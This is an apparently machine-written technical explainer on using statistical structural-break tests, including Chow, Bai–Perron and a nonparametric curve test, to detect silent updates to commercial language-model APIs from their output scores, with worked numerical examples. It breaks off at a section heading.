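# Structural-break tests for detecting silent model updates behind a commercial AI API: what they can and cannot flag

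## Silent model updates and what an outside observer can measure

Customers usually access a commercial language model through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's program sends a text, the prompt, to the provider's servers, which return the text the model generates. The weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, stay with the provider. An endpoint is one named model that one provider offers through an API, such as OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Because customers know the model only by its name, the provider can make a silent update, changing what it serves under that name without telling them.

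Structural-break tests are statistical procedures for deciding whether a series of measurements followed one pattern throughout or switched to another at some date. Economists developed many of them for series such as labour productivity. For an AI service, the measurements would be numerical scores that an observer computes from outputs, such as whether an answer is correct, how long it is, or whether the model refused. Scores in time order, often averaged by day, form a score series, and a lasting jump in that series may come from a silent update. Researchers who monitor real APIs have mostly used other tests, which compare two sets of outputs, so much of the case for using break tests here is inferred from how they behave in other settings.

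### Why a change matters

A safety or quality evaluation describes the model that the evaluators tested. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined whether an audit result stays valid that long. In 5,400 calls in September 2025, gpt-4.1 decided how much to invest in a startup, with only the founder's name and university varied. A year later, Facchini sent byte-identical prompts to the same dated model identifier. The pattern of nine measured biases had changed (p = 0.005 for all nine jointly), and the premium for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Another repeat five weeks later showed no detectable further change. The evidence is for a change in the overall pattern, because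 no single bias changed significantly under the stricter of the two analyses. The 2025 run also kept no record of which model the server reported.

If a model changes silently, earlier safety validation and guardrails may also no longer apply, as Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*.

### What can change behind a name

A provider can change a model most directly by altering its weights. Fine-tuning does this by training the model further on new examples, while quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but its arithmetic less precise. A provider can also leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's own), route some requests to a different model, or install new serving software, which may do the same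 calculation in a different order. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts such changes by layer and observes that current governance rules mostly apply to the weights, although many changes happen in the system around them.

An endpoint's name only partly protects customers from silent updates. Some names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a different model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the alias gpt-5.6 routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months. Other names refer to a snapshot, a single fixed version of a model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model ID never change, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can, and updates to them occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

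OpenAI has offered a response field called system_fingerprint, a code for its server configuration, which customers can watch for changes. But OpenAI supplies that code, so customers who use it to check which version answered are relying on the company's own reporting. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the model behind an API response is the one in the published safety evaluation.

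An observer who sees only outputs can therefore test only for a change in the distribution of outputs for the same prompt and settings, whatever its cause. The observer cannot detect a silent update that leaves this distribution unchanged, or one that affects only a service they do not query. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) provides an example of the second kind, from repeated requests that xAI's Grok 4 rate a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the web version, the ratings averaged 33, with a standard deviation of 31. Two weeks later, with no documented change of version, they averaged 71, with a standard deviation of 2. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times.

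### Outputs, and why they vary when nothing has changed

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, z_i for token i, and the server converts the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The server then draws the next token at random from these probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. With only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the more likely one has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At temperature zero, the server always picks the most likely token. Some endpoints don't let users set the temperature, and Facchini found that Claude Fable 5.1 is one of them.

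Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the P(i) at T = 1, for the few most likely tokens. These reveal much more than the token alone, because a small change in the model shifts them even when the most likely token stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested them through OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. They received them from 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%), so on many endpoints an observer has only the text. Availability can also vary among one provider's models. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user posted an error message in which the API refused log probabilities for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but another test in the thread obtained them from GPT-5.1.

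A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, which should in principle make it repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and their software chooses the order of additions to suit the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The same prompt can therefore pick up different rounding errors at different times, even when neither the user nor the provider has changed anything. The lab sent one request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times to an open model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab installed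 routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

This happens when two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compares a small open model's outputs when the same text is run alone and in a batch of 32. The leading token changed, or "flipped", at 62 of 32,640 steps, and in every case the top two logits had been within 0.05 of each other. The number of flips depended heavily on numerical precision. In a comparison on one graphics processor, 32-bit arithmetic gave no flips, the 16-bit format float16 gave 45, and bfloat16, which also uses 16 bits but keeps fewer significant digits, gave 320. Flips are rare per token, but everything after one can differ. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed at some point between the two conditions before the pair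 applied their remedy. A provider that silently lowers precision may therefore change the amount of noise in the outputs as well as their average.

Setting a random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, does not solve this problem, because a seed controls the sampling but leaves the batch effects in place (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). OpenAI's *Advanced usage* promises only "(mostly) deterministic outputs" to customers who set one, and its *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* warns that answers can differ even when the seed, the settings and the system_fingerprint all match. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the batch effects persist at higher temperatures because they change the token probabilities themselves. Requests may also run on different hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and found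 that the log probabilities fluctuated around a steady average.

A single changed answer is not evidence of an update, so the observer has to compare distributions. Server load probably complicates this comparison. If it follows the working day, scores from neighbouring hours will tend to move together even though the model is the same. Statisticians call this correlation over time serial dependence, and many tests are unreliable if they don't account for it.

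### Real traffic and fixed prompts

Scores can come from users' live requests or from a fixed prompt set. A company that has built a product on an endpoint can score the answers its users receive. This costs little extra and covers the uses that matter to the company, but nobody controls what the users ask. With a fixed prompt set, the observer chooses the prompts once and sends them unchanged at every check. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends both continuous monitoring of production metrics and "canary" test cases that pick up characteristic behaviour.

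A fixed prompt set costs money at every check (the system of Leshin and colleagues makes 800 short requests each time) and can miss a change that affects only other prompts. A provider could also learn to recognise the test prompts and answer them consistently while changing everything else. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues consider this possible but risky for the provider's reputation. Results can also vary even with the same prompts. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) reports audits of three models on four dates about two weeks apart, with identical probes and settings. The gap in accuracy between two levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much work the model does before answering, varied from date to date.

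A little algebra makes the difference between the two sources exact. Let x stand for a type of prompt, such as coding questions or legal questions. Write w_t(x) for the share of type x among the prompts at time t, and m_t(x) for the model's average score on that type. The average score at time t is

S_t = Σ_x w_t(x) · m_t(x)

where w is the input mix and m the model's response. Between an earlier time 0 and a later time 1, the change in the average splits into two sums:

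S_1 − S_0 = Σ_x [w_1(x) − w_0(x)] · m_0(x) + Σ_x w_1(x) · [m_1(x) − m_0(x)]

The first sum is the effect of an input shift, which is a change in what users ask. The second is the effect of a model change. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) similarly distinguishes a shift in prompts, which can occur while the model is frozen, from a shift in performance caused by an update to the deployment.

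Suppose 70% of prompts are easy, with a pass rate of 90%, and 30% are hard, with a pass rate of 50%. The average is 78%. If the easy share falls to 40%, the average drops to 66% with no change in the model. The average would also drop to 66% if the mix stayed the same and the model became 12 percentage points worse on both types. A change in the mix can also hide a decline in the model. If the model loses 4 points on both types while the easy share rises from 70% to 80%, the average stays at 78%.

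A fixed prompt set keeps the weights w constant, so the first sum is zero. With real traffic, an observer can try to hold them constant by tracking each prompt type separately, but the types have to be narrow enough. If coding questions get harder, for example, m for coding falls even though the model responds to every prompt as before.

### Testing for a change

Suppose an observer sends one prompt 200 times on a Monday and 160 answers pass. The following Monday, 140 of 200 pass. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. To test it, the observer can pool the 400 results, split them at random into two groups of 200, and repeat this many times. About 3% of these splits give a difference of 20 passes or more in either direction. That proportion is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis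 is true, not the probability that the model is unchanged.

A test that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5% has a size of 5%, meaning that it gives a false alarm at most about one time in twenty when nothing has changed. A daily check at this level could produce about 18 false alarms a year. Power is the chance of an alarm when something did change. If the true pass rate falls from 80% to 70%, the test above has a power of roughly 60%. If the rate falls only to 78%, the power is below 10%, so the lack of an alarm is very weak evidence that no such change occurred.

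The null hypothesis can also be that the model's parameters have not changed, as in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). An observer who sees only outputs cannot confirm this, since new serving software can change the outputs while the parameters stay the same.

In the Monday example the observer knew which two dates to compare, but the date of a silent update is unknown. A structural break is a date at which the parameters of a score series, or the function that links inputs to scores, change abruptly. In the simplest case, the average pass rate is 80% before some unknown day and 70% from then on, with random noise around both levels. A break test has to search for that day. Among a hundred candidate dates, one is likely to show a large before-and-after difference by chance, so the threshold for an alarm must be higher than for a single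 comparison.

### What "distribution-free" can mean

Many tests carry the label distribution-free, which promises validity without a particular probability law for the data. The label covers three separate properties.

A permutation test, which shuffles the scores, is exactly valid in finite samples. Its false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level for any number of answers and any distribution of scores, provided that the original arrangement is counted among the shuffles. The test assumes that every ordering of the data is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Serial dependence violates this assumption, so a change in server load between the two sampling dates could trigger an alarm by itself. Other tests have finite-sample guarantees that hold only under a specific probability model. The test that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues propose has one, but it assumes that an endpoint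 at very low temperature picks with equal probability among tokens tied for the highest logit.

Another property is a pivotal limit, which means that in large samples the test statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis does not depend on unknown features of the data. One table of thresholds therefore serves every case. In the example, the fall of 0.10 in the pass rate divided by its standard error of 0.043 gives 2.3. With many independent answers, this ratio closely follows the standard normal distribution whatever the underlying pass rate, so the 5% threshold is 1.96 for every endpoint. This approximation may be poor with 20 answers. If the answers are serially dependent, the standard error also needs correcting, or the threshold is wrong at any sample size.

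The last property concerns the regression function, which gives the expected score for each input, for example the pass rate as a function of prompt length. A test can leave the shape of this function open instead of assuming a straight line, which helps avoid one kind of false alarm. Suppose the pass rate falls slowly for short prompts and steeply for long ones. If users begin to send longer prompts, the best-fitting straight line changes its slope, and a test that assumes a straight line can report a break even though the model has not changed. Leaving the shape open does not relax assumptions about the noise, and the test may still need large samples and limits on serial dependence.

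## The Bai–Perron test for breaks at unknown dates

Suppose an observer sends the same 200 prompts to an endpoint every day for 90 days and records the share of answers that pass. The pass rate averages 0.82 through day 60 and 0.78 from day 61. If each answer passes or fails independently, one day's rate has a variance of about 0.82 × 0.18 / 200 = 0.00074, or a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. For simplicity, the calculations below use this variance after the drop as well. No single day's rate can reveal a 4-point fall against that much noise, but all 90 days together may. These figures are invented, so the results below do not describe a real API.

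### From a known date to an unknown one

Sometimes the observer suspects a particular date, perhaps because the provider announced a release that day. A test devised by the economist Gregory Chow then compares the average before the date with the average after it:

F = (ȳ₁ − ȳ₂)² / [s² · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here ȳ₁ and ȳ₂ are the two averages, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of days in each, and s² is the variance of a day's score around its average. For a split after day 60, F = 0.04² / [0.00074 × (1/60 + 1/30)], which is about 43. When nothing has changed, F exceeds about 3.8 only 5% of the time, so 43 is very strong evidence of a change.

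A significant result is much weaker evidence of when a change happened than that one happened, because it may reflect a change at some other time, as Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*. Splitting the example after day 45, when nothing happened, still gives an F of about 17. An observer who tests only the date in a provider's changelog could easily blame the wrong event.

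Because the date of a silent update is unknown, the test computes F for every possible date and keeps the largest value, called the sup-F statistic (short for supremum). The documentation of the statistics package EViews credits this approach to Quandt, who proposed it in 1960. The threshold for sup-F was hard to find because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there was a break, and the usual theory of the F test doesn't cover parameters that vanish under the null hypothesis. Andrews (1993) solved the problem in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*.

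The threshold depends on how much of the sample the observer searches. The rule that leaves out candidate dates too near either end is known as trimming. These are the 5% thresholds for a change in one coefficient, such as an average, from the corrected table that Andrews (2003) published:

| Share of the sample trimmed at each end | 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| 50% (the midpoint is the only candidate) | 3.79 |
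| 45% | 5.65 |
| 25% | 7.87 |
| 15% | 8.68 |
| 5% | 9.71 |

Each extra date is another chance of a large difference, so searching more dates raises the threshold. With 15% trimming, the 90-day series has 63 candidate dates, which would need a threshold of about 11 if the tests were independent. The actual threshold is lower because moving the split by one day moves only one score from one average to the other, so neighbouring dates give nearly the same F. The observer still needs some trimming because the threshold grows without limit as the trimmed share shrinks to zero.

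The statistic is pivotal in large samples, so these thresholds are approximately right for any noise that meets some general conditions. The example's statistic of 43 exceeds all of the thresholds.

### Several breaks

A provider may update an endpoint more than once, or undo an update that went badly. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the search to several unknown dates. Their article first circulated as a working paper, Bai and Perron (1995), which sets out a regression with m breaks and therefore m + 1 segments:

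y_t = x_t′β + z_t′δ_j + u_t, for t from T_{j−1} + 1 to T_j

The score on day t is y_t, and T_1, …, T_m are the unknown break dates. The coefficients δ_j on the inputs in z_t take a new value in each segment, the coefficients β on the inputs in x_t stay the same throughout, and u_t is noise. With a fixed prompt set, z_t can be the number 1, which makes δ_j the average score in segment j. The observer might add a weekend indicator to x_t if weekend load affects the scores.

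For any choice of dates, least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared residuals, or SSR, a residual being the gap between a score and its fitted value. The estimated break dates are those that give the smallest SSR of all. The F statistic for k breaks measures how much the breaks improve the fit:

F(k) = [(SSR_0 − SSR_k) / kq] / [SSR_k / (T − (k + 1)q − p)]

SSR_0 comes from the model without breaks, q is the number of coefficients that may change, p is the number held constant across breaks, and T is the length of the series. With one break in an average, the statistic is the same as Chow's. The largest value of the statistic over all permitted sets of break dates is sup-F(k).

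Trying every set of dates looks expensive. If each segment must last at least five days, there are about 8.3 million ways to place five breaks in 90 days. All of them, however, draw on the same 3,741 possible segments. Bai and Perron's algorithm computes the SSR of each segment once and then builds up the answer by dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by storing the solutions to smaller ones. It finds the best single break for every possible end date, uses those results to find the best pair, and so on:

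SSR(m breaks, days 1 to t) = min over s of [SSR(m − 1 breaks, days 1 to s) + SSR(no break, days s + 1 to t)]

The result is the exact minimum. When some coefficients stay constant throughout, the program has to alternate between estimating them and searching for the break dates, but a few rounds are usually enough.

Suppose a provider makes an update after day 30 and reverses it after day 60, so that the pass rate goes from 0.82 to 0.78 and back. A single break fits this poorly because, wherever it falls, one of the two averages mixes good days with bad ones. The best one-break F is only about 8, while the two-break F is about 22. Bai and Perron's tables, which use 5% trimming, give thresholds of 9.63 for one break and 8.78 for two, so the one-break test would probably miss a reversal that the two-break test flags easily.

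Something similar happens in one of their own applications, to British inflation. On annual data from 1948 to 1987, the one-break test is not significant at any conventional level, but the two-break test is significant at 5%. The estimated dates are 1973, the year of the first oil shock, and 1980, whereas earlier economists had argued for a single change around 1967, as the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates came to an end. The constant term in the regression jumped from 0.021 to 0.130 at the first break and fell to 0.011 at the second.

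An observer of an API rarely knows how many changes to expect. The double-maximum test takes the largest of sup-F(1), sup-F(2) and so on, usually up to sup-F(5). Allowing for more breaks raises the threshold only slightly, from 9.63 for a single break to 10.17 in the same tables. A weighted version rescales the statistics so that the test doesn't favor any particular number of breaks. Casini and Perron (2018), in their review *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, call the double-maximum tests arguably the most useful for deciding whether anything changed. In simulations, these tests had almost as much power as a test that uses the correct number of breaks.

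If there is at least one break, the next step is to count the breaks. The sequential test compares a model with l breaks against one with l + 1. It holds the l estimated dates fixed, searches for a single additional break inside each of the l + 1 segments, and keeps the largest F. The thresholds rise with the number of segments searched, from 9.63 for the first break to 11.14 for the second, 12.16 for the third and 12.83 for the fourth. The observer continues until a test fails to reject. In the reversed update, this procedure would probably stop at once and report no breaks. Casini and Perron therefore advise against applying it mechanically. They recommend running a double-maximum test first and, if it rejects, starting the sequence from at least one break.

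The observer can also count breaks without testing, by using an information criterion. This adds a penalty for each break to a measure of the model's misfit, and the observer picks the number of breaks with the lowest total. Newer versions penalize a break date as heavily as three ordinary coefficients, and Boldea and Hall find it surprising that researchers don't use them more. In one set of simulations, these versions worked better than the sequential test when the noise was correlated over time, though nobody has proved that they find the right number of breaks in that setting.

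### Correlated days

Everything so far has treated the days as independent. If server load makes neighbouring days resemble each other, errors in the same direction come in runs and don't cancel out in an average as fast as independent errors would. The variance that matters for averages is the long-run variance:

long-run variance = σ² · (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + …)

where σ² is the ordinary variance and ρ_k the correlation between scores k days apart. If the correlation is ρ after one day, ρ² after two and so on, the bracket adds up to (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). That is 3 for a daily correlation of 0.5 and 9 for 0.8. Sixty days then carry about as much information as 20 independent days, or fewer than 7.

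For a change in an average, Bai and Perron correct F by multiplying it by the ordinary variance and dividing it by the long-run variance. If the day-to-day spread in the example stays the same, F drops from 43 to about 14 at a correlation of 0.5 and to about 5 at 0.8. The threshold at 15% trimming is 8.68, so the test would still detect the break at a correlation of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

The statistic also varies by chance around these values. If we count only alarms at the true date and assume the observer knows the correlation exactly, the chance of an alarm is practically 100% when days are independent, about 80% at a correlation of 0.5, and less than 25% at 0.8. Searching over other dates raises the last two figures somewhat.

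False alarms are common without the correction. An uncorrected test with a nominal size of 5% would give a false alarm about 26% of the time at a correlation of 0.5 and about 51% of the time at 0.8, even if it tested only a single known date. Searching over dates raises these rates further.

In practice the observer must estimate the correlation from the same 90 scores, and Casini and Perron note that even corrected tests can have the wrong size when the correlation is strong. The estimate will also be too high if the observer uses residuals around one average for the whole series. These residuals include the break itself, and a step looks like strong correlation because the days before it are all high and those after it all low. If the days in the example are truly independent, the estimate from such residuals is about 0.3, and F falls from 43 to about 15. If the pass rate had dropped by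 20 points instead of 4, the estimate would be about 0.9 and F only about 5, so the test would miss the larger change.

Statisticians call this non-monotonic power. It is one reason Casini and Perron advise against the Lagrange multiplier form of the test, which uses residuals from the model without breaks. Boldea and Hall, however, recommend using those residuals to estimate the variance in the Wald form, a close relative of the F statistic that can allow for correlation and changing variance. They argue that residuals from short segments are imprecise and cause too many false alarms, as simulations of a related class of models showed. Both concerns are sound, but they lead to opposite choices of residuals. Someone watching an endpoint for large changes would do well to compute the statistic both ways and, above all, to plot the series.

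### How precisely the test dates a break

The estimated date matters if the observer wants to match a break to a release, an outage or a complaint from users. Its precision depends on the size of the change relative to the noise. For a change in an average, Bai and Perron's results give an approximate 95% confidence interval of

estimated date ± 11 × (long-run variance) / (size of change)²

In the example, the confidence interval for the break date extends about 5 days on either side of the estimate if the days are independent, 15 days if the correlation between consecutive days is 0.5, and 46 days if it is 0.8. The last interval is too wide to fit within the series.

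Adding more months of data leaves the error in the estimated break date about the same, because only the days near the break carry information about when it happened. Running more prompts per day would reduce the error, provided the noise comes from the individual answers and not from something they share, such as load. With 800 independent prompts a day instead of 200, the interval shrinks to little more than a day on either side of the estimate.

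Bai and Perron's second application shows how much the size of a change affects how precisely it can be dated. They tested for breaks in the average US real interest rate, using quarterly data from 1961 to 1986 and the same model as for daily pass rates, with a correction for serial dependence. They found two breaks. The average fell by 3.16 percentage points in 1972, with a confidence interval for the date running from the second quarter of 1971 to the last quarter of 1973. It rose by 7.44 points in 1980, with an interval extending only one quarter either side.

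Such intervals tend to be too narrow when the change is small. Casini and Perron describe an alternative that contains the true date about as often as it should, but it can cover the whole sample, even after a large break, if the errors are correlated. In *Validating multiple structural change models*, Zeileis and Kleiber repeated Bai and Perron's later empirical examples in a different program. They confirmed most of the findings but could not reproduce some of the intervals, apparently because of numerical problems in the original software.

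### Recent changes and short episodes

Trimming also limits the spacing between breaks. With 15% trimming, which Boldea and Hall describe as the usual choice, every segment must contain at least 15% of the sample. In a 90-day sample that is 14 days (13.5 rounded up), so the last possible break falls after day 76. The test can't date a change that first appears in the last 13 days.

The test may still raise an alarm. If the pass rate drops by 4 points from day 80, the last permitted segment contains 3 good days and 11 bad ones, and F is about 15 if the days are independent. The observer would learn of the change but date it several days too early. If the correlation between successive days is 0.5, F is about 5, and the test would probably not raise an alarm until more days of data arrived. The Bai–Perron test is designed for a finished series, so an observer who reruns it every morning needs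 stricter thresholds, because each run is another chance of a false alarm.

Short episodes are even harder to detect. Suppose the pass rate falls by 4 points for five days in the middle of the series and then recovers. Since the segment around the episode must last 14 days, it also contains nine normal days, and the two-break F is only about 1.5. Reducing the trimming to 5% allows a five-day segment, but F is still only about 5, against a threshold of 8.78, because there are too few bad days. Shorter segments also make it harder to correct for serial dependence, because five scores are too few to estimate a correlation well.

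Boldea and Hall suggest two other methods for breaks that are close together or near the edge of the sample. The adaptive lasso is a regression that penalises changes in the coefficients from one date to the next, and mixed-integer programming searches for the best set of break dates under constraints the user chooses. Both have settings the observer must tune. Neither has a false-alarm rate, because they estimate the breaks without testing for them.

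### What the tables take for granted

The tabulated thresholds rest on several assumptions. In plain words:

- The coefficients are constant within each segment and change all at once at a break.
- The breaks are few, and each segment takes up a fair share of the series.
- The noise may be correlated over time, but the correlation has to fade. Scores that wander without returning to any level fall outside the theory. If the regression uses yesterday's score as an input, the remaining noise must not be correlated at all.
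- Extreme scores are rare enough for averages to behave well. Pass rates meet this condition automatically, because they lie between 0 and 1.
- When there is no break, the second moments of the inputs and the errors are stable. This means that their variances, and the way they vary together, stay the same from the start of the series to the end.

With a fixed prompt set, the only input may be a constant, so the last condition only requires the noise to stay steady. A silent move to lower numerical precision could violate it by making the pass rate more erratic without changing its average. An observer could also violate it by cutting the daily sample from 200 prompts to 50 halfway through. Casini and Perron report that a change in the variance of the errors can distort the test severely. With live traffic, the mix of prompts is also an input, and a shift in that mix can make the thresholds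 wrong too.

Gradual rollouts violate the first condition. A provider may send 5% of requests to a new version on the first day, 10% on the second, and so on up to 100%, so the observer's pass rate changes gradually. The sup-F test can still detect such a change, because Andrews proved that it has some power in large samples against any pattern of non-constant parameters. If the pass rate falls from 0.82 to 0.78 over 20 days centred on day 60, F is still about 32, assuming independent days. The test flags the change, but the single date it reports is misleading.

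The test is more misleading when the fall is slower. If the same fall takes all 90 days, F is about 12 for a split in the middle, and the observer would report a break around day 45, when nothing special happened. The sequential test would keep adding breaks to a steady fall of 20 points, making it look like a series of steps. Adding a time trend to the regression doesn't solve this. According to the software company Estima, the Bai–Perron method can handle a line whose level and slope both change, or one whose level jumps while the slope stays fixed, but not one that bends without a jump. A rollout begins with such a bend. A regression with a trend also needs its own thresholds, because Bai and Perron derived their tables for inputs that do not trend.

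### Thresholds from the data themselves

Boldea and Hall advise researchers to always obtain critical values from a bootstrap, even where the tables apply. A bootstrap creates artificial series that resemble the real one but contain no break. For daily pass rates, the observer would subtract the overall average from each score, multiply each residual by +1 or −1 at random, add the average back, and compute sup-F on the result. After 400 or 1,000 repetitions, the threshold is the sup-F value that only 5% of the artificial series exceed. Each residual keeps its position and size, so if the noise grows halfway through the real series, it also grows in the artificial ones. In simulations, these thresholds were more accurate than the tables for samples of realistic length.

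They also recommend a stricter significance level for each test when the observer looks for several breaks in sequence. Up to five tests at the 5% level could together give false alarms well over 5% of the time. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so with a maximum of five breaks each test runs at the 1% level. In the 90-day example, this raises the threshold for a first break from 8.68 to 12.16. An F of 43 still exceeds it, but at a correlation of 0.5 the higher threshold lowers the chance of catching the drop at its true date from about 80% to about 60%.

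The bootstrap does not yet handle serial dependence. Flipping signs at random destroys any correlation between neighbouring days, so the artificial series have fewer sustained swings than the real one and the threshold comes out too low. The proofs that this bootstrap works with several breaks assume uncorrelated errors, and Boldea and Hall point out that nobody has extended them to correlated errors. They conjecture that resampling blocks of consecutive residuals would work. With that method they prefer the plain F statistic to the Wald form, which needs a separate estimate of the correlation in every short segment. The blocks must be long enough for the correlation to die out within them. At a daily correlation of 0.8, scores ten days apart are still correlated at about 0.1, and a 90-day series contains only nine separate blocks of that length.

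## Break tests without a linear model or a noise law

With live traffic, the average score can fall because users ask harder questions, and the relation between prompts and scores is often not linear. Roy, Podder and Deb (2024), in *Nonparametric method of structural break detection in stochastic time series regression model*, developed a break test that compares whole curves. It doesn't assume a formula for the curve or a particular probability distribution for the noise. They designed it for financial series and did not try it on an API, so the API examples below are illustrations.

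### Comparing curves instead of averages

The test starts from the model

Y_t = μ(X_t) + σ(X_t) · ε_t

For an API, Y_t would be the score of the answer at time t and X_t a feature of the prompt, such as its length. Then μ(x) is the expected score for prompts of length x, σ(x) is the typical size of the random variation around that score, and ε_t is noise with variance 1. A break is a date when μ or σ changes.

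A break in μ is better evidence of a model change than a break in the average score. If users send more long prompts, the average score can fall, but μ stays the same because μ(x) is the expected score over prompts of length x only. A break in μ still doesn't prove that the model changed, because the mix of prompts at a given length can change too. If 300-word coding problems replace 300-word essay questions, the expected score at 300 words can fall even though the model responds to each prompt as before.

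The observer splits the series in the middle and estimates μ separately in each half. The estimate at length x is a weighted average of the scores for prompts of similar length:

μ̂₁(x) = Σ Y_t · K((x − X_t) / b) / (n · b · f̂(x)), summing over the first half

The kernel K gives the most weight to prompts with lengths close to x and none to those further from x than the bandwidth b. Each half contains n answers, and f̂(x) is the estimated density of X, or how common prompts of about length x are. Both halves share one f̂, so a shift in prompt lengths between them can create a gap even if μ is constant.

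A wider bandwidth b averages more answers but blurs the curve. Where μ bends, the weighted average has an error that grows with b². Roy and colleagues remove most of this error by doubling the estimate at bandwidth b and subtracting the estimate at bandwidth √2 · b, which cancels the b² term.

They then divide the gap between the two curves by its standard error:

G(x) = |μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₂(x)| / √(2 · φ · σ̂²(x) / (n · b · f̂(x)))

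Here σ̂²(x) is the estimated variance of the noise at x, and φ is a constant that depends on the kernel. The test statistic T is the largest G(x) on a grid of points spaced 2b apart. If μ has not changed, each G(x) behaves in large samples like the absolute value of a standard normal variable. The largest of m such values approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many random quantities:

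P(T ≤ B_m(z)) → exp(−2e^(−z))

B_m(z) = √(2 log m) + [z − ½ log log m − log(2√π)] / √(2 log m)

Neither formula involves μ, σ or the noise law, so the statistic's large-sample distribution does not depend on them. A test at the 5% level needs a threshold of z = 3.66. The article's formula for z does not match the limiting distribution and gives 2.28. With that threshold, the false-alarm rate would approach 19% as the sample grows.

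Suppose an observer has 2,000 pass-or-fail answers, with a pass rate of about 80%, and uses the logarithm of prompt length as X, rescaled to run evenly from −2 to 2. The article sets the bandwidth to the length of the series raised to the power −0.2, which is 0.22 here. (This rule ignores the units of X, so if the observer measured length in words, a window of 0.22 would never hold two different lengths.) The grid then has ten points, and the 5% threshold is 3.07. At each point, the estimate from one half of the series is about as precise as a plain average of 60 answers, so the standard error of the gap between the two halves is about 7 percentage points. The two curves have to differ by about 22 points somewhere to set off an alarm.

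The curve test loses a lot of power when the change is the same for all prompts. If the pass rate falls by 10 points at every length, comparing the two overall averages is almost certain to detect the change, but the curve test detects it only a little over a third of the time. The curve test is better when changes offset each other. If the pass rate drops by 30 points on the longest quarter of prompts and rises by 10 points on the rest, the average stays the same, but the curve test would usually flag the change.

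The test for a break in σ works the same way. The observer estimates the variance curve in each half from the squared residuals and compares the largest standardised gap with the same thresholds. This could reveal a change that makes response lengths more erratic without altering their average, such as a silent move to lower numerical precision might cause. The test adds nothing for pass-or-fail scores, because their variance is always μ(1 − μ). To test both curves together, Roy and colleagues apply a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which tests the stronger result at 2.5% and, if that is significant, the other at 5%.

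### Finding dates by repeated halving

Because the test compares the two halves of the series, it works best when the break falls in the middle. If the model changes after day 60 of 90, a third of the second half still comes from the old model, so the gap between the halves shrinks by a third.

Roy and colleagues use an algorithm called CPFind to find breaks at unknown dates. It tests the midpoint of the series. If the test rejects, the algorithm records the midpoint as a candidate and repeats the procedure in each half, until the segments are shorter than a minimum the user sets. It then tests each candidate again, using only the data between its neighbours, and drops those that are no longer significant.

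Halving can miss an update that is later reversed, a weakness that a Bai–Perron search over all dates does not have. Suppose a provider updates a model after day 30 of 90 and reverses the update after day 60. Each half then contains 30 days of the original model and 15 days of the changed one, so the two curves are the same on average. The midpoint test has no difference to detect, so the algorithm stops and reports no break.

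The dates are also coarse, because the algorithm only considers breaks at halves, quarters, eighths and so on of the sample. Roy and colleagues, for example, related the daily price of Bitcoin to the previous day's public interest in it, from January 2020 to September 2024, and found breaks on 7 March 2021 and 8 July 2023. They connect these dates with institutional investment in Bitcoin and with the market's later recovery. But the dates fall almost exactly a quarter and three quarters of the way through the sample, which are two of the algorithm's candidate positions. The relation may well have changed, but the algorithm would have given much the same dates if the changes had come months earlier or later.

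In simulations with 1,000 observations and up to four breaks, CPFind miscounted the breaks by 0.4 to 0.8 on average. A rival method, PELT, miscounted them by 1.3 to 3.8, usually by finding too many. The breaks CPFind detected were on average 18 to 170 observations away from the nearest real one. Roy and colleagues also describe a version that tries many split dates instead of only midpoints. They prove that it finds the right date in large samples, but it takes more computation.

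### Which assumptions API data meet

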